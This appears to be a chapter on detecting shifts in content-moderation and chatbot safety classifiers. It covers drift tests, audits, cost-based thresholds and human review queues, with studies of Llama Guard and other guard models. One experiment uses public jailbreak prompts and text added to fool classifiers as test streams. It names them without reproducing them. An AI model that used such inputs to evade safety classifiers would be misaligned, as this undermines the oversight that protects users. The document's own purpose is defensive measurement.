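To find out whether 0.12 is large, an analyst can use a permutation test, as *Failing Loudly* (2018) does. The analyst mixes the two samples, splits the mixture at random into two new ones and recalculates MMD², repeating the split 1,000 times. If fewer than 50 of the splits give a value of at least 0.12, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

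*Failing Loudly* also tests a method that trains a second model to distinguish old messages from new ones. If nothing has changed, this model does no better than guessing on messages it has not seen before. If it does better, the messages it most confidently identifies as new are worth labelling, since the safety classifier's errors on them would suggest that the change has hurt accuracy.

### Small changes that last

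A test on the latest 100 or 200 scores uses no earlier evidence, so it can miss a small but lasting change. A cumulative sum test (CUSUM) adds up small deviations over time. Let *x* be the block rate in hour *t*, *μ* its usual value and *k* an allowance for noise (here a number, not a kernel). The running total is

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t*) − *μ* − *k*).

In ordinary hours, the allowance pulls the total back towards zero. A lasting increase makes the total climb, and the test raises an alarm when the total passes a fixed limit.

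For example, a platform's block rate might average 3.0%, with an hourly standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The company sets the allowance at 0.25 points and the limit at 2.5. If the average block rate rises to 3.5%, the running total grows by about 0.25 points an hour and passes the limit after about ten hours. A simpler rule that raises an alarm only when a single hour exceeds 4.5% would take about 44 hours on average. If the hourly deviations are independent and normally distributed, both rules raise a false alarm about every four to six weeks, so the first rule detects the change sooner without raising more false alarms.

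CUSUM can also track any of the other signals, such as the share of scores above 0.5. It needs a stable usual value, which is a problem on platforms whose traffic differs between night and day. Comparing each hour with the same hour in previous weeks removes much of that variation.

### Why repeated tests multiply false alarms

A 5% critical value limits false alarms for one comparison. A company that tests every hour makes 24 comparisons a day, and if these are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

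1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 71%.

A company that checks five signals in each of 20 languages every hour runs 100 tests an hour. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the company should expect about five false alarms an hour. Overlapping time windows share many messages, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows more slowly than it would if the tests were independent, but it still grows as long as monitoring continues.

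The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the tests, so each of 100 tests uses a threshold of 0.05%. It works even if the tests are related, but it makes each one less sensitive. It also requires a fixed number of tests, which continuous monitoring doesn't have because it has no natural end.

Leong instead set the limit by experiment. For each classifier, Leong replayed 50 streams of unchanged traffic, recorded each stream's highest KS statistic and set the limit at the 97th percentile of those maximums. This accounts for the overlapping windows and the length of the stream, but a 97th percentile estimated from only 50 values is imprecise. The false-alarm rate should have been about 3% but ranged from 2.0% for one classifier to 9.5% for another. Some of the streams used to check these rates had also been used to set the limits, so the true rates may be higher.

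A betting test can control false alarms over any length of time. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on each new score that the average has changed. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The guarantee requires the exact usual average, which a company can only estimate. In Leong's comparison, when both methods had the same reference data, the betting test took an average of 35.7 messages to detect a change and KS took 27.5.

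### A test of four classifiers and five kinds of change

In the main experiment, Leong ran a KS monitor on the scores of four classifiers: DeBERTa, Text-Moderation (a related model), Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 from one of five altered collections: harmful prompts reworded by GPT-4o, prompts in Singlish (colloquial Singaporean English), long conversations, public jailbreak prompts (attempts to get around a chatbot's safeguards) and prompts with text added to fool a classifier.

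Leong ran 800 combinations and counted a detection only if the monitor raised its first alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream with no change. The monitor met this standard in 86.8% of runs. The mean delay was 39.7 messages with a window of 100 scores and 45.6 with a window of 200. The monitor eventually raised an alarm on all 800 changed streams, so the 106 failures were all false alarms, either before the change or on the unchanged stream.

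The delay depended on both the classifier and the kind of change. These are the averages in messages, with the two window sizes combined.

| Classifier | Reworded | Singlish | Long conversations | Jailbreaks | Added text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 25 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 47 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 44 | 28 | 28 |

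Added text was the slowest change to detect with DeBERTa and the fastest with Llama Guard. So a company that tests its monitor on one classifier can't assume the monitor will work as well on another.

Real emergencies would usually take longer to detect, because the traffic in these streams switched entirely from old material to new. Leong also simulated weaker changes, in which only part of the traffic was new. To detect the change in at least 80% of runs, KS needed new material to make up 20% of the traffic. CUSUM needed only 4%, and took about 930 messages at that level. At 12%, CUSUM took 88 messages, while KS took 1,421 and detected the change in only 55% of runs. The simulation used artificial scores for DeBERTa and started both tests exactly when the change began, so the difference may be smaller on a real platform.

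Leong calibrated the KS monitor on one kind of harmless prompt and then tested it on a mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the monitor on the mixture brought the rate down to 2.6%. Creative writing was the main cause of the increase, even though Leong had excluded the 62% of creative prompts that DeBERTa scored as unsafe. Leong tested only DeBERTa this way. Of two runs with CUSUM, one showed almost no increase in false alarms and the other produced a false alarm on every stream. A platform that calibrates only on quiet weeks should expect more false alarms during elections and football finals.

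These experiments measured how quickly a monitor detects a constructed change in scores, not whether the classifiers had become less accurate. The original prompts were harmless and most of the new ones were harmful, so even a perfect classifier would have produced different scores and triggered an alarm. In the long conversations, the software kept only the first 1,000 characters, so 200 of the 300 examples contained only harmless text, and the monitor still raised alarms. *DriftGuard* (2026), a system for updating toxicity classifiers, also starts from the observation that a detectable change need not reduce safety.

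MMD on embeddings had this limitation too. In Leong's tests, it detected the change in all 120 streams as soon as a full window of new messages was available. Because it detected every change equally fast, the delay did not indicate which changes were serious.

### Separate monitors for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, monitor "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts separately so that an alarm indicates which error may have increased. A wrong "safe" verdict means the classifier missed harm, and a wrong "unsafe" verdict means it flagged something harmless.

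The method requires the company to label some examples in advance under its own written policy. The company then trains two small models called probes, one for each verdict. A probe takes the classifier's internal representation of a message and estimates the probability that the verdict is right. The system tracks how often this estimate falls below 0.5 and below 0.95, and CUSUM tests raise an alarm when either rate stays above its usual level.

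Sandoval and Topcu tested the monitor with Llama Guard 3 on recorded exchanges between users and chatbots. After 2,000 ordinary items, they began adding material from one of ten harm categories that the probes had not been trained on, such as fraud or disinformation. Its share of the traffic rose steadily from zero to 30% over the next 19,000 items. They ran each category ten times, and the monitor detected the new material in every run, when it made up a median of 11.5% of the traffic. The share reached that level after about 7,300 items, roughly 420 of them from the new category.

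In every run, the monitor for "safe" verdicts raised the first alarm. This was the right monitor because the errors in these categories were mainly missed harm. The researchers also built two streams of harmless items that Llama Guard tended to block. In all 20 runs with those streams, the monitor for "unsafe" verdicts raised the first alarm, at a median share of 5.7%.

Detection alone is not a strong reason to choose this method over a simpler one. A KS test on the classifier's scores also detected all ten categories in every run, at a median share of 13.4%. It raised no false alarms in 90 runs without a change, compared with 14 for the new monitor. The probes' advantage is that they separate the two errors and can correct verdicts. Across three classifiers and two datasets, reversing the verdicts that the probes rated as probably wrong caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe items the classifiers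 had missed. The reversals increased the share of harmless items blocked in three of the six combinations and reduced it in the other three.

After an alarm, the company labels 300 recent items and retrains the probes without changing the classifier. It accepts the update if, on another 300 labelled items, recall is at most five percentage points below its earlier level and the false-positive rate is at most five points above. If the update fails, the company labels another 300 items and tries again, up to four times. An update passed in 79 of 100 simulated episodes, 64 of them at the first attempt. The median number of labels used was 600, and the maximum was 1,500.

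Recall improved in only 44 of these 79 repaired episodes, stayed the same in 27 and fell in eight, with a median change of 1.4 percentage points. An episode could count as repaired without improving because its recall had never fallen far enough to fail the test. The recall estimates also had a standard error of three to seven points, about as large as the permitted loss of five points, so some updates probably passed or failed by chance.

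A long crisis could also make the monitor less sensitive. In another experiment, Sandoval and Topcu introduced several categories one after another, adding each to the reference traffic after repairing the probes. Two of the five sequences ended when a new category raised no alarm. By then the reference traffic included three or four earlier categories, so the monitor treated more suspicious material as normal. A company can guard against this by keeping a fixed baseline from before the crisis as well as the updated one.

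The method requires access to the classifier's internals, which a company that buys moderation through an online service may not have. With Llama Guard on the same dataset as the monitoring test, probes that used only the score caught 10% of the missed unsafe items, while probes that used the internal representation caught 35%. The score gives little sign of an error because the items a classifier misses often have confident "safe" scores.

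### When a classifier stays confident

Average confidence gives a reliable estimate of accuracy only while the classifier is calibrated to current traffic. An estimate from a separate probe has the same limitation. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) uses estimated errors in place of true ones and calibrates the alarm limit. In its tests, the method kept false alarms under control even though the estimates were imperfect, but it can still miss new errors that the estimator does not detect.

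Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, show that a classifier can stay confident after its accuracy has fallen. They used two Qwen language models to turn news comments into embeddings and trained simple toxicity classifiers on them. They then added noise to the embeddings to simulate an update of the underlying language model, without retraining the classifiers. AUC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Average confidence fell by only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73, and the classifier made 72% of its errors with a confidence above 0.8.

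This happens because the classifier multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means toxic and a negative one means harmless, and the further the total is from zero, the higher the classifier's confidence. Random noise changes the sign of many totals but leaves them, on average, about as far from zero as before.

The noise in the experiment is much larger than the paper describes. The paper says that changing an embedding by 2% of its length, which turns it by about 1°, is enough to make the classifier useless. But its formula adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of about 900 coordinates, which adds up to about 0.6 of the embedding's length and would turn it by roughly 31°. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that tiny changes can break a classifier. The noise also simulates a model update, not new topics. The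 result still shows that a company can't rely on average confidence to detect a failure. If a company updates the model that produces the embeddings during a crisis, it should test the classifier on labelled examples before relying on it again.

*Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) explains that tests on unlabelled messages can't detect pure concept drift, in which only the correct judgement changes. For example, Meta's 2023 rule on hostage videos did not alter any video's score or embedding. A company knows when it changes its own rules, but it may not know that a familiar phrase has become a threat or that a health claim has turned out to be true. It therefore needs to check the classifier regularly against newly labelled messages, even when no monitor has raised an alarm.

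### Checking removals with labels

An audit of removals starts with a random sample of the posts the system removed in a given period, including those nobody appealed. Reviewers label each post under the rule in force when the system acted. They should see the whole post, including its caption and all its images. Mixing in some posts that stayed up prevents reviewers from assuming that every post broke a rule.

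If reviewers find that 120 of 400 removals were wrong, the estimated error share is 30%. The standard error is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 400) ≈ 0.023,

and the 95% interval runs from about 26% to 35%. This is precise enough for most decisions, and at a minute per post, ten reviewers can label the sample in 40 minutes. The interval depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on whether the platform removed 10,000 posts or ten million.

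To find out whether the error share has risen, the company needs a similar audit from before the event. If 80 of 400 removals were wrong then, the increase is ten percentage points, with a 95% interval of about four to 16. With samples of 100, the interval would include zero, and the company couldn't be confident that anything had changed. Such a baseline is difficult to reconstruct later, so a small weekly audit is worth running in quiet times.

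The error share among removals is 1 minus precision, so it also changes with the base rate. The false-positive rate avoids this problem, and when harmful posts are rare the company can estimate it from the same audit:

false-positive rate ≈ block rate × share of blocks that were wrong.

On the emergency day in the invented example, the platform flagged 6.7% of posts, and 89% of those flags were wrong. Wrongly flagged posts therefore made up 5.9% of all posts, which is close to the true false-positive rate of 6%.

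Repeated audits create the same problem as repeated tests on scores, because a company that compares the results every day will eventually see an increase in errors by chance. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes tests for continuous monitoring with labels, including labels that arrive late or in batches. These tests raise an alarm only when errors have risen by more than the company has chosen to tolerate, so harmless changes in topic or vocabulary are ignored.

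A chatbot developer can audit blocked requests in the same way, but should also sample from all answers to find refusals and false denials that were not labeled as blocks.

### Finding missed harm

A random sample of posts left up is much less informative. In the emergency example, the platform left up about 2.8 million posts, of which 7,500 (0.27%) were harmful. A sample of 400 would contain about one harmful post on average, and about a third of such samples would contain none. When a sample of *n* posts contains no harmful ones, the upper end of the 95% interval for the harmful share is roughly 3/*n*. For 400 posts that is 0.75%, or 21,000 missed posts, so recall could be anywhere from about 52% to 100%. Reviewers would have to label about 37,000 randomly sampled posts to find 100 harmful ones.

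It is more efficient to divide the posts into groups, or strata, and collect more labels from those where misses are likely. The table shows a hypothetical division of the posts left up in the emergency, with 400 labels for each group.

| Posts left up | Number | Missed harm | Expected misses in 400 labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Score just below the threshold | 100,000 | 5,000 | 20 |
| Lower score, mentions the event | 100,000 | 1,500 | 6 |
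| All others | 2,599,300 | 1,000 | 0.2 |

The auditor finds about 26 misses among the 1,200 labelled posts, compared with about three in a simple random sample of the same size. To estimate the total, the auditor multiplies the share of misses in each group by the number of posts in that group and adds the results. Each miss in the top two groups represents 250 posts. Applying the raw share of misses, 26 in 1,200, to all posts would give an estimate of about 61,000 missed posts, eight times the true number.

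Sampling by score alone would find mainly borderline cases. The misses that an emergency adds may have very low scores, because the classifier doesn't recognise the new slur or threat. The company also needs to sample by topic, using the list of fast-growing words, user reports and posts on which two classifiers disagree. It should still label some of the remaining posts, since harm could be spreading on a subject that nobody has thought to check. The estimate for these remaining posts will be imprecise. Finding no misses in 400 labelled posts would still be compatible with more than 19,000 misses among 2.6 million, so the company should report this estimate separately from the more precise ones.

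Each language also needs its own sample. If 1% of a platform's posts are in Burmese, a sample of 400 drawn from all posts contains about four Burmese ones, which is too few to estimate the error rate in that language. A separate sample of 400 Burmese posts gives the same precision as 400 English posts would, although the company may struggle to find enough reviewers who know the language and the local context.

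A language model can label far more posts than people can, but even a small error rate is a problem when harm is rare. Sandoval and Topcu used GPT-5-Nano as a judge, and its labels matched the human labels on 92% of items in one dataset and 93% in the other. Suppose a much better judge wrongly marks only 1% of harmless posts as harmful. If the true share of missed harm is 0.27%, the estimate from its labels will be almost 1.3%. People should therefore check the posts it marks as harmful and a sample of those it marks as harmless.

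### Why appeals are a biased sample

Appeals can supply labels without extra review, because a reviewer has already checked each disputed decision. However, they are not a random sample of removals, and they provide almost no information about harmful content that the classifier missed.

Appeals data can distort comparisons between groups when some groups appeal more often than others. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts in each of two languages. Speakers of the first language appeal 10% of these removals, while speakers of the second appeal only 1%, perhaps because the form is badly translated. If reviewers decide every appeal correctly, the platform restores 100 posts in the first language and ten in the second. If it estimated errors from restored posts, it would count ten times as many in the first language, although it made the same number in both.

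An emergency can also change how many people appeal. Before a war, a platform might wrongly remove 1,000 posts a week, receive appeals against 5% of those removals, and restore all 50 posts. If wrongful removals then triple but an internet blackout cuts the appeal rate to 1%, it restores only 30. A manager who watched only the number of restored posts would think the system had improved.

The outcome of an appeal can be wrong. The reviewer may apply the same mistaken reading of the rule as the classifier or see only part of the post, as happened with the eating disorder posts. A company that retrains its classifier on these decisions would teach it those mistakes, and the new training data would mostly reflect the people most likely to appeal.

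Appeals are still useful for finding new kinds of error. If 50 people contest the removal of posts about the same hospital within an hour, a moderator should look at those posts at once, whatever the overall error rate is. To estimate the overall rate, the company has to sample appealed and unappealed removals separately and weight each result by its share of all removals. YouTube's figures for 2020 did not include the error rate among unappealed removals. If that rate is around 10%, an audit of 400 unappealed removals would measure it to within about three percentage points.

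## Setting the threshold when the two errors cost different amounts

An audit can estimate how many posts a company wrongly removes and how much harm it misses, but not which error is worse. Moving the threshold reduces one error and increases the other, so the company has to decide how bad each is compared with the other.

### The cost rule

Let *W* be the cost of a wrongful removal, *M* the cost of a miss and *p* the probability that a post is harmful. If the company removes the post, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*W*, because the removal is wrong with probability 1 − *p*. If it leaves the post up, the expected cost is *pM*. Removal is the cheaper choice when (1 − *p*)*W* < *pM*, which means

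*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

If the scores are calibrated, *p* is the score and the right-hand side is the threshold. The threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, if a miss does four times as much harm as a wrongful removal, and 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, if the reverse is true.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the rule in general form and warns against measuring costs from different baselines. He criticises a well-known table of loan costs that assigns a cost to refusing a good customer but none to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash is the same either way. A platform would make a similar mistake if it counted lost evidence as a cost of removal and preserved evidence as a benefit of leaving the post up, because the same loss would then enter *W* twice.

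The right threshold depends only on how bad a wrongful removal is relative to a miss, so anyone who knows a threshold can work out the ratio behind it. A company that removes only posts scoring above 0.95 is acting as if a wrongful removal were 19 times as bad as a miss. A company with a threshold of 0.2 removes posts that score just above it even though four out of five of them are harmless. Elkan gives the similar example of a bank that blocks a large card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate.

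Some common methods of choosing a threshold also imply a ratio between the harms of the two errors, which the company may not have intended. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), a study of classifiers that guard chatbots, reports two thresholds for each classifier. The first maximises Youden's *J* (recall minus the false-positive rate). For a calibrated classifier, this puts the threshold at the base rate. If 1% of posts are harmful, the company would remove every post that scores above 0.01, as if a miss were 99 times as bad as a wrongful removal. The second, "pessimistic" threshold is the lowest score of any known harmful example, so that the classifier misses none of them. A single mislabelled example could pull this threshold close to zero, and a threat in new slang could still score below it.

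### Calibrating the scores

The rule gives the wrong threshold if the scores are poorly calibrated. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general-purpose language models as moderators on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, and found all six overconfident. A standard fix is temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant fitted to labelled examples. With a constant of 2, a score of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1). In Hu's tests, fitting one constant per model reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6.

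Temperature scaling keeps the scores in the same order and never moves a score across 0.5, so a company with a threshold of 0.5 would make the same decisions as before. With a threshold of 0.8, it would now leave up the post that had scored 0.9.

A model with a small average gap can still be a poor moderator. Of the five models Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the smallest gap, but it missed 54% of the harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B was almost perfectly calibrated on harmful items but badly calibrated on harmless ones, flagging 85% of them.

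With some classifiers, most changes to the threshold barely affect decisions. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard model that reasons before giving a verdict. 
Its scores were practically 0 or 1 in 99.8% of cases, so thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8 would produce nearly the same decisions. When the researchers limited false positives to 1%, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall. A company that expects to move its threshold in an emergency should check beforehand that enough scores fall between the two extremes.

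On unfamiliar material, a classifier's scores can become unreliable as probabilities but still rank cases usefully. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested models that estimate whether a guardrail's verdict is right. On datasets unlike their training data, even the best-calibrated combination had a gap of about 20 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, but the models were still good at ranking correct verdicts above wrong ones. In the first hours of an event, using scores to decide what reviewers see first is therefore safer than treating them as probabilities.

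### Correcting for a changed base rate

The odds that a post is harmful depend on its content and on the base rate, *b*. If the change is pure label shift and the new base rate is *b′*, then

new odds = old odds × [*b′* / (1 − *b′*)] / [*b* / (1 − *b*)].

Elkan proves an equivalent formula. Suppose a company calibrated its classifier when 1% of posts were harmful, and an attack raises the share to 5%. The odds that a post is harmful rise from 1/99 to 1/19, a factor of 5.2. Multiplying the odds for a score of 0.30 by this factor raises them from 0.43 to 2.23, so the corrected score is 0.69. If an influx of harmless footage instead lowers the share to 0.2%, the factor is about 0.2, and a score of 0.80 becomes 0.44.

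| | Base rate rises from 1% to 5% | Base rate falls from 1% to 0.2% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Corrected value of a score of 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Corrected value of a score of 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Old score that now means 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.95 |

Instead of correcting the scores, a company can move the threshold, as the last row shows. If it wants to act only when a post is at least 80% likely to be harmful, it should lower its threshold to 0.43 in the first case and raise it to 0.95 in the second. An emergency can require either change, because the base rate can fall even when harmful posts increase. After an attack, for example, harmful posts may double while harmless news and messages of sympathy grow tenfold.

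The company also has to estimate the new base rate. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, recommend an older method that needs no new labels. It corrects the scores using a first guess at the base rate, averages the corrected scores to get the next guess, and repeats until the estimate settles. The method requires calibrated scores, which modern neural networks usually don't produce. Alexandari and colleagues found that, with suitable calibration, it was competitive with newer methods that require retraining the classifier.

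A simpler estimate uses the share of posts that the classifier flags, *q*, together with its recall, *r*, and false-positive rate, *f*:

*b′* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

With a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%, a flag rate of 6.4% implies a base rate of 5%. But the flag rate would also be 6.4% if the base rate were still 1% and a new disease name had raised the false-positive rate to 5.6%. The company would then wrongly conclude that harm had increased fivefold and multiply the odds for every post by 5.2. A harmless question about the disease, which the classifier had wrongly scored at 0.30, would rise to 0.69, while a threat in new slang with a score of 0.02 would rise only to 0.10. The correction would increase wrongful removals and catch little of the missed harm, because it can't change the order of the scores.

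*RLSbench* (2023) compared methods for cases where the base rate changes and the examples within each class change too. Adjusting for the base rate still improved results consistently, but how well the methods estimated it depended on how the classes had changed. New labels are a safer guide. If reviewers check 200 recent posts with scores near 0.30 and find 138 harmful, the company can use 0.69 as the probability that such a post is harmful, with a 95% interval of about 0.63 to 0.75. If they find only four, the scores have become unreliable. Reviewers need a separate sample of posts that mention the event.

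### Two thresholds and limited reviewers

The company can also send posts to human reviewers. If a review costs *H* and the reviewer is always right, review is the cheapest choice for scores between *H*/*M* and 1 − *H*/*W*. Suppose a review costs 1, a miss 5 and a wrongful removal 20. Without reviewers, the company would remove posts that score above 0.8. With them, it leaves up posts below 0.2, removes those above 0.95 and sends the rest to reviewers.

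Sending posts to human reviewers can prevent removals in cases that machines handle badly. After the Instagram breast cancer case, Meta improved how well its systems recognise relevant text in images. The Oversight Board reports that in 30 days in early 2023, the change helped send reviewers 2,500 more posts that Meta would previously have removed.

Reviewers are scarce even in normal times. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook figures for 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts a month for each reviewer. The company therefore has to decide which posts are most worth reviewing.

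In this invented example, a team can check 30,000 posts a day. A wrongful removal is four times as bad as a miss, so the threshold for automatic removal is 0.8.

| Score | Posts per day | Best action without review | Expected cost per post | Total cost |
|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 0.95 | 20,000 | Remove | 0.20 | 4,000 |
| 0.85 | 10,000 | Remove | 0.60 | 6,000 |
| 0.70 | 20,000 | Leave up | 0.70 | 14,000 |
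| 0.50 | 30,000 | Leave up | 0.50 | 15,000 |
| 0.30 | 50,000 | Leave up | 0.30 | 15,000 |

Without reviewers, the errors cost 54,000 a day. A correct review saves a post's whole expected cost, so the team should check the posts scored 0.70 and 0.85, which saves 20,000. Checking the posts scored 0.50, where the classifier is least certain, would save 15,000. Checking the 30,000 highest-scoring posts would save only 10,000, because the system would have correctly removed most of them anyway.

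If the company never removes a post without a moderator's approval, each review prevents a miss with probability *p*, so the best order changes to highest scores first. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) suggests giving moderators a mixture of high-scoring and uncertain posts in that situation. If ten times as many people will see a post, both errors may do ten times as much harm, which leaves the threshold the same but makes a review ten times as valuable.

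Now suppose an emergency triples the number of posts at every score. With fixed thresholds, the system would send 90,000 posts a day to a team that can check 30,000. The backlog would grow by 60,000 a day, and after the first day a new post would wait two days, by which time most of its audience may have seen it. The company should instead send reviewers a narrower range of scores. The team would prevent the most cost by checking half of the posts scored 0.70. This prevents 21,000 of the total cost of 162,000, or 13%, compared with 37% on the ordinary day.

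Lykouris and Weng propose a rule that narrows the range automatically. It sends a post to review only if the expected loss from deciding without a person is greater than the loss from delaying other posts, estimated from the number of similar posts waiting. In their simulations, this worked substantially better than rules that ignored the queue. They also reserve some reviews for posts whose labels would improve the classifier most, since only reviewed posts get labels.

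Their model assumes that reviewers are always right, unlike those in the eating disorder cases. For posts scored 0.95 in the invented example, a reviewer who is wrong 20% of the time would do slightly worse than automatic removal, with an expected cost of 0.23 per post compared with 0.20.

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, tested this division of labour on real posts. Native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, and the researchers estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall. But about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores, so reviewers checking that group would find roughly one hateful tweet in every 22.

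The researchers then simulated a team that checked tweets with high scores and many early reactions first. With the number of moderators the company had reported, the team prevented 24.5% of users' exposure to hate on average across six languages. About 1,000 moderators could greatly reduce exposure in German, while Arabic would need at least ten times as many. These estimates come from an ordinary day, and an emergency could increase the number needed. They also depend on moderators acting soon after a tweet appears.

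### Warning screens and other milder actions

A warning screen does less damage than removal if the post is harmless, but it also prevents less harm if the post is harmful. Let *w* be the cost of putting a screen on a harmless post and *e* the share of the harm that the screen prevents. The screen is better than no action when

*p* > *w* / (*w* + *eM*),

and removal is better than the screen when

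*p* > (*W* − *w*) / (*W* − *w* + (1 − *e*)*M*).

Suppose again that *W* is 4 and *M* is 1, that screening a harmless post costs 0.2, and that screening a harmful one prevents half the harm. The company should leave posts alone below 0.29, screen them from 0.29 to 0.88 and remove them above 0.88. This removes fewer posts than a single threshold of 0.8, but it screens many harmless posts that would otherwise have been left alone.

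The Oversight Board warns that milder actions may also be disproportionate, and it objected when Meta stopped recommending the restored Al-Shifa Hospital video. For some material, a milder action prevents almost no harm. The Board argues that labeling a sexual deepfake doesn't help the person shown, because the harm comes from people sharing and viewing it. If *e* is zero, the label is never the best choice under the formula.

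In a chatbot, fallback can lower *W* in a similar way. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) tested combinations of actions on simulated platforms. Moderation that chose among several kinds of action and adjusted them using feedback had the lowest overall losses in two scenarios, and the platform recovered better after an outside shock. How well a real platform would recover depends on how closely its users resemble the simulated ones.

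### The dispute over the costs

Suppose one adviser thinks a miss is four times as bad as a wrongful removal, and another thinks the reverse. The first would set the threshold at 0.2 and the second at 0.8. Both would leave up posts that score below 0.2 and remove those above 0.8, so they disagree only about the posts in between. Those posts are good candidates for human review or a warning screen.

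People who favour a low threshold argue that a platform can restore a deleted post but can't undo a killing by a mob. Tonneau and colleagues cite research linking online hate to attacks on refugees in Germany and to the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar. Chatbot developers apply the same reasoning to biological weapons, and Anthropic's safety margin amounts to a very high value of *M*.

The formula is of little use at such extremes. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as an over-refusal, the threshold is about 0.0001. To check whether one in 10,000 requests with that score is really harmful, the developer would have to label about 100,000 of them to find ten harmful ones. In practice, the developer would be blocking a whole subject based mostly on a judgement about catastrophe and very little on the score. *M* should also include only the harm that the block prevents, which is small if the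 same information is easy to find elsewhere.

People who favour a high threshold point out that wrongful removals can be irreversible too, because a warning may be outdated by the time it is restored and evidence may be lost. Removing political speech can also keep people from learning what their government is doing. *W* is therefore larger when appeals are slow or an internet blackout prevents them.

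The rule also doesn't account for who is affected by errors. It gives the same total for 1,000 wrongful removals spread across the world as for 1,000 in one besieged city. In the city, each further removal may do more damage than the last because fewer witnesses remain. A company can raise *W* for such a place or limit the error rate for each group, but minimising the total won't by itself protect a small group.

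The legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues in *Governing Online Speech* (2021) that large platforms will always make both kinds of error, so the public should ask what error rates are acceptable and which errors a platform should prefer. In March 2020, for instance, Facebook banned advertisements for medical masks to stop people from exploiting the pandemic. Its automated systems then blocked volunteers who were sewing masks for medical staff, while some scammers' advertisements still ran. These examples don't settle whether the ban was worthwhile or how strictly Facebook should have enforced it.

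American free-speech law generally favors letting harmful speech through over suppressing protected speech. Douek thinks platforms need to weigh the risks on both sides. When platforms sent their moderators home in 2020, they could have used less automation and let more harmful content through, but Douek argues that spam and dangerous falsehoods would quickly have made the services unusable.

One objection is that safety and free expression have no common unit. Justice Antonin Scalia compared such balancing to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Douek replies that anyone who writes rules for speech has to balance these interests anyway. The cost formula supports this reply, since every threshold implies some ratio between the harms of the two errors. But the formula doesn't make that ratio legitimate, and Douek accepts that platforms have no special competence or public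 mandate to choose one.

Companies may also excuse avoidable errors as inevitable. Zuckerberg called Facebook's failure to remove a militia's event page in Kenosha, Wisconsin, an "operational mistake". Reporters later found that users had reported the event 455 times, 66% of all event reports that day. More reviewers or a better system for handling reports could have reduced missed harm without causing more wrongful removals. A company can defend its threshold as a tradeoff between the two errors only if it has also tried to reduce both, and outsiders need its error rates to judge whether it has.

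### Meta's higher thresholds since January 2025

Meta raised its thresholds in January 2025, knowing it would miss more harmful content. In the video announcing this, Zuckerberg called it a tradeoff and said Meta would "catch less bad stuff". The company kept searching automatically for illegal and severe violations but began to rely more on user reports for lesser ones. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), it also switched off some error-prone systems and required several layers of review before certain removals.

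Meta estimated that 10% to 20% of its removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. It reported halving mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the reduction as more than 75%. But the number of mistakes also falls when a company removes less. According to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, Meta removed 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier. If the share of wrong removals had stayed the same, the number of mistakes in that category would have fallen by 54%.

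Precision is a better measure of whether the remaining removals are right. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the first global figures, over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). This suggests some improvement on December 2024, but the December 2024 estimate left out large spam attacks and the later figures may cover different actions. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the company labels a sample of removed content, sometimes with two reviewers and a third to settle disagreements, and the measure covers most but not all of its enforcement. Precision is also an average, so removals of posts that score just above the threshold are probably wrong much more often than 9% of the time.

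The evidence on missed harm comes mainly from prevalence, Meta's estimate of the share of content views that go to rule-breaking content. These are the figures for violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---:|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More people sharing it, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
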